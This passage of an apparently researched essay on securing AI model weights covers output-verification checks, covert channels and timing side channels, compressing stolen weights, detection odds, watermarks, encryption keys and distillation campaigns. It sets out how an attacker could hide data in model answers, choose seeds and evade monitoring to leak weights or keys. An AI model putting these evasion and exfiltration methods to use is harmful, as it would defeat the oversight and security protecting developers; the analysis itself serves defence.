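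The delay from these checks doesn't multiply with the delay from compressing customers' answers. If the checks leave 0.08 usable bits per token, 500 billion tokens can carry 5 gigabytes of hidden data whether or not the company compresses the answers. The company still needs a cap on total uploads, as in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, because the checks cover only answers and a thief might find another way to send data.

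### What the checks depend on

The sample has to be unpredictable, because a thief that knew which answers the warden would check could leave those alone, and the checks would find nothing. If the thief tampers with 1% of answers, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one tampered answer, however large the total traffic is. If the warden needs 100 tampered answers to be sure, 12,460 checks give about the same chance of including that many. Both numbers are tiny for a company that sends out 500 million answers a day (1 terabyte at 2 kilobytes each).

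Checking a sample of answers hardly helps to catch a hidden key, even if the sample is perfectly private. If one answer in 500 million has been tampered with, the chance that it is among the 460 sampled is less than one in a million. The company could instead check every answer before sending it, which might increase the computing needed to write the answers by a fifth to a third. Each 280-token answer could then carry only about 22 hidden bits at the published limit, so a key would have to be spread over a dozen answers.

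The verifier also has to be trustworthy, which is harder to ensure. Somebody who can take over the company's main servers may well be able to take over the verifier too, which Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge as a core challenge. They suggest running it on isolated hardware with simple code that rarely changes, or having several teams run independent verifiers. These precautions are more practical here than on the main servers because speed matters less. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, but it only needs to send out its verdicts, so the company can restrict its connection very tightly. The log needs protection too, because if a server can send a customer one answer and log another, the verifier will approve an answer that nobody received.

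Rinberg and colleagues say in their description of the threat that the outside partner can choose the seeds, but in an appendix they assume that the attacker can't choose or influence them. It is safer to build the system so that the appendix's assumption holds, because an attacker inside the server who could pick the seed could send data through that choice while every token passed the check.

The last major assumption is that there are no side channels, such as the timing of replies. In the previous section's example, timing could carry an extra 1.25 gigabytes a day, a quarter of the 5 gigabytes that the checks still let through. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

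They also list thefts in which the weights never pass through the answers. In one, an attacker copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a backup service and then needs only the decryption key. If a compromised server can access that key, a dozen ordinary answers could leak it at the published limit, while leaking the weights themselves would take 200 days of the company's entire output.

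## How few bits can give away a model

The 200-day estimate assumes that a thief needs every bit of a one-terabyte model. But a rougher copy may be good enough, and a thief who already has part of the secret has less left to steal. The thief can therefore need far less than a terabyte, and sometimes no more bits than there are in a key.

### Weights at about one bit per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights. A newly trained model usually stores each parameter in 16 bits, but companies often reduce this to 8 or 4 to make the model cheaper to run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how much smaller a thief could make the weights before leaking them. A company needs its compressed model to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

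The experiment used two open models from the Qwen family. The table gives the repaired copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5% |
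| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The main claim is 16-fold compression for a loss of 1.6 percentage points. It refers to the 1.15-bit copy of the smaller model, so 14-fold would be more accurate. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, which shows that the model's ability came from the compressed copy, not the repair.

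MMLU may make the copy look better than it is. On ordinary web text, the 1.15-bit copy typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for larger models is only suggestive. Brown and colleagues found they could compress Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter while keeping its weights close to the originals. That would be a 160-fold reduction, but they didn't have the resources to test fully what the compressed model could still do. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop abstract by Brown and Mazeika, claimed "up to" 16-fold compression, and the 2026 abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold. The largest model with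 a full set of test results has 7 billion parameters, about 1/400 of Musk's figure for Grok-4.

These reductions are also measured from 16 bits per parameter. If a one-terabyte model already uses 4 bits per parameter, reducing that to 1.15 cuts the data the thief must send by a factor of only 3.5.

Even so, a thief who compresses the weights can cancel out much of what a company gains by limiting its outgoing data. When the company compresses its customers' text to a tenth of its size, stealing the uncompressed weights takes ten days, but stealing them takes 15 hours if the thief can compress them 16-fold.

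### The chance of finishing undetected

Brown and colleagues use a simple model of the risk. If p is the chance that the company detects the theft on any given day, then

days needed = compressed size ÷ daily leak

chance of success = (1 − p)^days.

The table applies this to a one-terabyte model leaking at 5 gigabytes a day, the most that the checks in the previous section would allow.

| Amount to leak | Days | Success if p = 0.1% | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 10% |
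|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, no compression | 200 | 82% | 13% | Under one in a billion |
| 288 GB, reduced from 4 bits to 1.15 | 57.5 | 94% | 56% | 0.2% |
| 62.5 GB, reduced 16-fold | 12.5 | 99% | 88% | 27% |

With a 1% daily chance of detection, 16-fold compression turns a theft that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. Compression makes much less difference at 0.1%, the value Brown and colleagues chose, because even the uncompressed, 200-day theft usually succeeds.

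The paper's example is a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, which total 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can hide data in up to 10% of what those accounts receive. The next table uses these upper limits, so its times are the shortest these assumptions allow.

| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Time for full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
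|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is optimistic for the thief, because the smaller Qwen model had already lost 8 points at 28-fold compression. The type of output matters even more than the compression, since adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the server with the language model's weights sends out only text.

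The fixed p is harder to accept because it implies that a thief should always go faster. At 50 gigabytes a day, the uncompressed theft would take 20 days and succeed 82% of the time, even though ten times as much hidden data should be easier to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and assume that attackers would adjust their activity to keep p fairly low, which is reasonable if a thief can judge how much the company will overlook.

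Suppose instead that every gigabyte has the same chance, h, of giving the thief away. Then

chance of success = (1 − h)^gigabytes.

The rate no longer appears in the formula, so for a given h, the thief's chance of success depends only on the effective size. If h is 0.2%, the thief has a 13% chance of getting the full terabyte and an 88% chance of getting the 62.5-gigabyte version. Slowing the channel would delay the theft but wouldn't make it more likely to fail, unless the model went out of date first.

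The formula also treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, but a monitoring system that misses a new technique on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's monitoring can't detect the theft at all, and otherwise a 2% chance that it catches the theft each day. The average chance of catching it on the first day is still 1%. But the 200-day theft now succeeds 51% of the time instead of 13%, while the success rate of the 12.5-day theft hardly changes, at 89%. If nobody is sure that the monitoring works, a long transfer therefore protects the company less than the formula suggests.

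A thief also risks getting caught while compressing the weights, because this takes computing power on the company's servers. At p = 1%, though, the thief would still do better to compress them 16-fold unless the chance of getting caught at that stage were above about 85%.

### Watermarks and other changes to the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the model's weights. In the first, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model extra training to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the compressed copy were 10% larger, a theft that would have taken 12.5 days would take less than 14.

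In 2023, Buck Shlegeris proposed another defence, which keeps changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a capable attacker could largely undo these changes. They made a single layer of a model usable again with little computing power, although relearning a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not enough on its own.

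They were most positive about watermarks. A watermark here is a 128-bit message hidden in the weights that records when and where the company made that copy. If a stolen copy turns up later, the owner can prove where it came from and work out which server leaked it. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second on one high-end processor. After the researchers trained the marked model further, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message.

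This test was much easier for the mark to survive than a real theft would be. The further training used 1.2 million tokens, while repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took a billion. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark or report whether it survives their own compression, which discards more than nine-tenths of the bits.

A watermark doesn't prevent theft either, and the owner needs the stolen weights to read it. It could help against a thief who publishes or sells the model, but probably not against a government that keeps the model to itself. The best argument for watermarks is that they cost almost nothing.

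### Private adapters and small models

Sometimes most of the model is already public. A company may download an open model, train a private adapter for it, and run both on its own computers. A thief then needs to steal only the adapter. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts the size of an adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes.

To estimate the traffic of a small organisation, the post's author asked about 20 colleagues how much data their work with AI models sent out. The total was around 5 gigabytes a week, or 0.7 gigabytes a day. If a company capped its outgoing data at that rate, a thief could take an adapter in 20 minutes to 8 hours. The post also gives an example in round numbers, in which stealing a 100-megabyte adapter under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day takes 2.4 hours.

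That is a tenth of the post's estimate for a leading model. This company sends out a thousand times less data, but its adapter is 10,000 times smaller than the leading model. A thief could steal the adapter in one evening, after the staff had gone home.

The defences for large models would slow the theft of an adapter by the same factor. Compressing the outgoing text to a tenth of its size would extend the 2.4 hours to about a day. If checks on the model's answers left only 0.5% of the gigabyte for hidden data, stealing the adapter would take 20 days. But an organisation of 20 people is less likely than a large AI company to have security staff who would notice the theft in that time.

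Some complete models, such as those that recognise objects or gestures on a portable device, are smaller than an adapter. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) considered a device whose tampered chip leaks its model through the device's ordinary Wi-Fi signals. They calculated the times in the table for a channel of about 25,000 bits per second.

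| Model | Size | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 8-bit version | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, 32-bit version | 247 KB | 79 seconds |
| Object detection | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture recognition | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Image classification | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a weak signal, a receiver may need up to nine passes to correct the errors, which would take nearly 18 hours for the largest model. The device leaks data only while transmitting, so it may also have to stop and resume later. These times are still practical for an attacker within Wi-Fi range, whereas one terabyte would take ten years at the same rate.

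The experiment used two radio boards and supplied the weights from outside, since the sending board had no room for an AI processor. It shows that the channel can carry a small model, but it did not test a complete device.

### The key to an encrypted copy

All of these thefts start with weights that the thief can read, but a company can encrypt its weights so that nobody can use them without a key. The encrypted copy is as large as the original, and a thief can't usefully compress it because encrypted data looks random. But as with the file encrypted with a DES key, a thief who already has the encrypted copy needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits.

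Encryption therefore splits the secret into a large encrypted model and a tiny key, which can leak by different routes. A thief might spend months taking the encrypted model, and the company may guard encrypted copies less closely. The key can then leak through almost any channel. At 5 gigabytes a day, it leaks in about half a millisecond. At 0.002 bits per second, Gligor's limit for the key-generating site, it leaks in a day and a half.

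Replacing the key doesn't help once the thief has the encrypted copy, because the old key still opens it. So the old key stays valuable for as long as the weights do. If the weights stay valuable for a year, Gligor's rule would limit the leak to 256 bits over that year, or about 0.000008 bits per second. The same rule gave a limit of about 250,000 bits per second for the weights themselves, roughly 30 billion times higher. No company could measure all of its possible covert channels against such a low limit, let alone enforce it.

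Using more keys doesn't help much either. If the company divided the weights into 1,000 pieces and gave each its own key, the thief would need 256,000 bits, which is still only 32 kilobytes. If the company calculated all 1,000 keys from one master key, the thief would need 256 bits again. (An RSA key may also protect the encryption key, in which case half of one prime could be enough.)

As with the signing key on the air-gapped computer, a better solution is to keep the key in separate hardware. A hardware security module uses keys on request but is designed never to release them. An attacker who takes over the server can still use the module to decrypt the weights, but gets only the weights and not the key, and so has to leak a terabyte, or perhaps 62.5 gigabytes after compression. The module raises the effective size of the secret from 256 bits to hundreds of billions of bits without slowing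 any channel.

For this to work, the module must decrypt the weights only for the protected system, or a thief could send it the stolen copy piece by piece to be decrypted. The key must also have no readable copy elsewhere, such as in an old backup or an administrator's files.

The weights remain exposed while the model runs, because ordinary processors can calculate only with decrypted numbers. Some newer processors keep those numbers in a protected area that the rest of the server can't read. If that protection holds, an attacker who controls the rest of the server can't read the weights, so the rate of the covert channels no longer matters.

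Brown and colleagues left hardware protection out of their risk model. They say one form of it, in which some Nvidia processors run only authorised software, is promising but not universal and may have limitations. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks broke hardware protections that people had trusted for years. A company that buys protected processors would therefore be unwise to remove its limit on outgoing data.

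### A method that fits on a page

The method used to train a model can be worth more than the weights, because a rival with enough processors and data can use it to train every later model. The method can also be short enough to leak through the low-bandwidth channels that RAND's report on algorithmic insights warned about.

A published result shows how small a useful secret can be. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about four times as much text, did better than a model with 280 billion parameters trained with the same computing power. Someone who already trained large models could have used most of this result after reading only "Train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter". That sentence is 368 bits at 8 bits per character, which takes about six minutes to leak at 1 bit per second.

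DeepMind published the result, so nobody had to steal it. The sentence would also have been useless to anyone without the processors, data and engineers to train a large model. As with a password from a list, the secret's effective size depends on what the thief already has.

Most methods are longer than one sentence, and the complete code and settings for training a model may take many megabytes. But a competent rival could write much of that code without help, so the few choices it would not have thought of may still fit on one page.

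An employee can take such a secret without a covert channel, by remembering a page and repeating it to a new employer. The company can't then replace the method as it would replace a key. It can only hope that it finds a better one, or that its rivals would soon have discovered the old one themselves.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who use fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

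In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic listed distillation among seven areas of misuse in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that the accusations had grown to cover seven Chinese companies. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and reached nearly 3 million a day.

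If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens of 2 bytes (nobody has published the true figure), that campaign received about 300 gigabytes in total and 6 gigabytes on its busiest day, slightly more than the 5 gigabytes a day that a thief could hide in a terabyte of checked traffic. But none of the campaign's data was hidden, and a check that reran the model would find nothing wrong, because every answer was exactly what the model should have written. Encrypting the weights would make no difference, and a limit on outgoing data would stop this copying only if it also turned honest customers away.

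Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, according to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Brown and colleagues likewise say that distilled models typically perform much worse than their teachers. A thief who wants the whole model still has a reason to steal the weights, but one who wants a good programming assistant may not.

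The volume of answers is also a poor guide to their value. In some of the exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade work against a set of criteria, and developers can use such grades to train another model. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits. If all 150,000 exchanges had returned only a grade, the grades would have totaled about 62 kilobytes, less than any adapter in the post's range.

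US officials treat the copying as a serious loss. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Anthropic also has a stake in them, since it supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes.

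Defending against distillation depends on recognising who is sending the prompts. One prompt from a campaign looks harmless, so Anthropic searches for thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. Google similarly disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

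According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newest safeguards cut the data collected by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. The safeguards may also have pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models, according to unverified reports cited by IBTimes UK.

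NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that a student model learns less from those answers. This reduces the value of each answer without reducing the number of bits. The company has to identify the copiers correctly, though, because an honest customer suspected by mistake would get the altered answers too.
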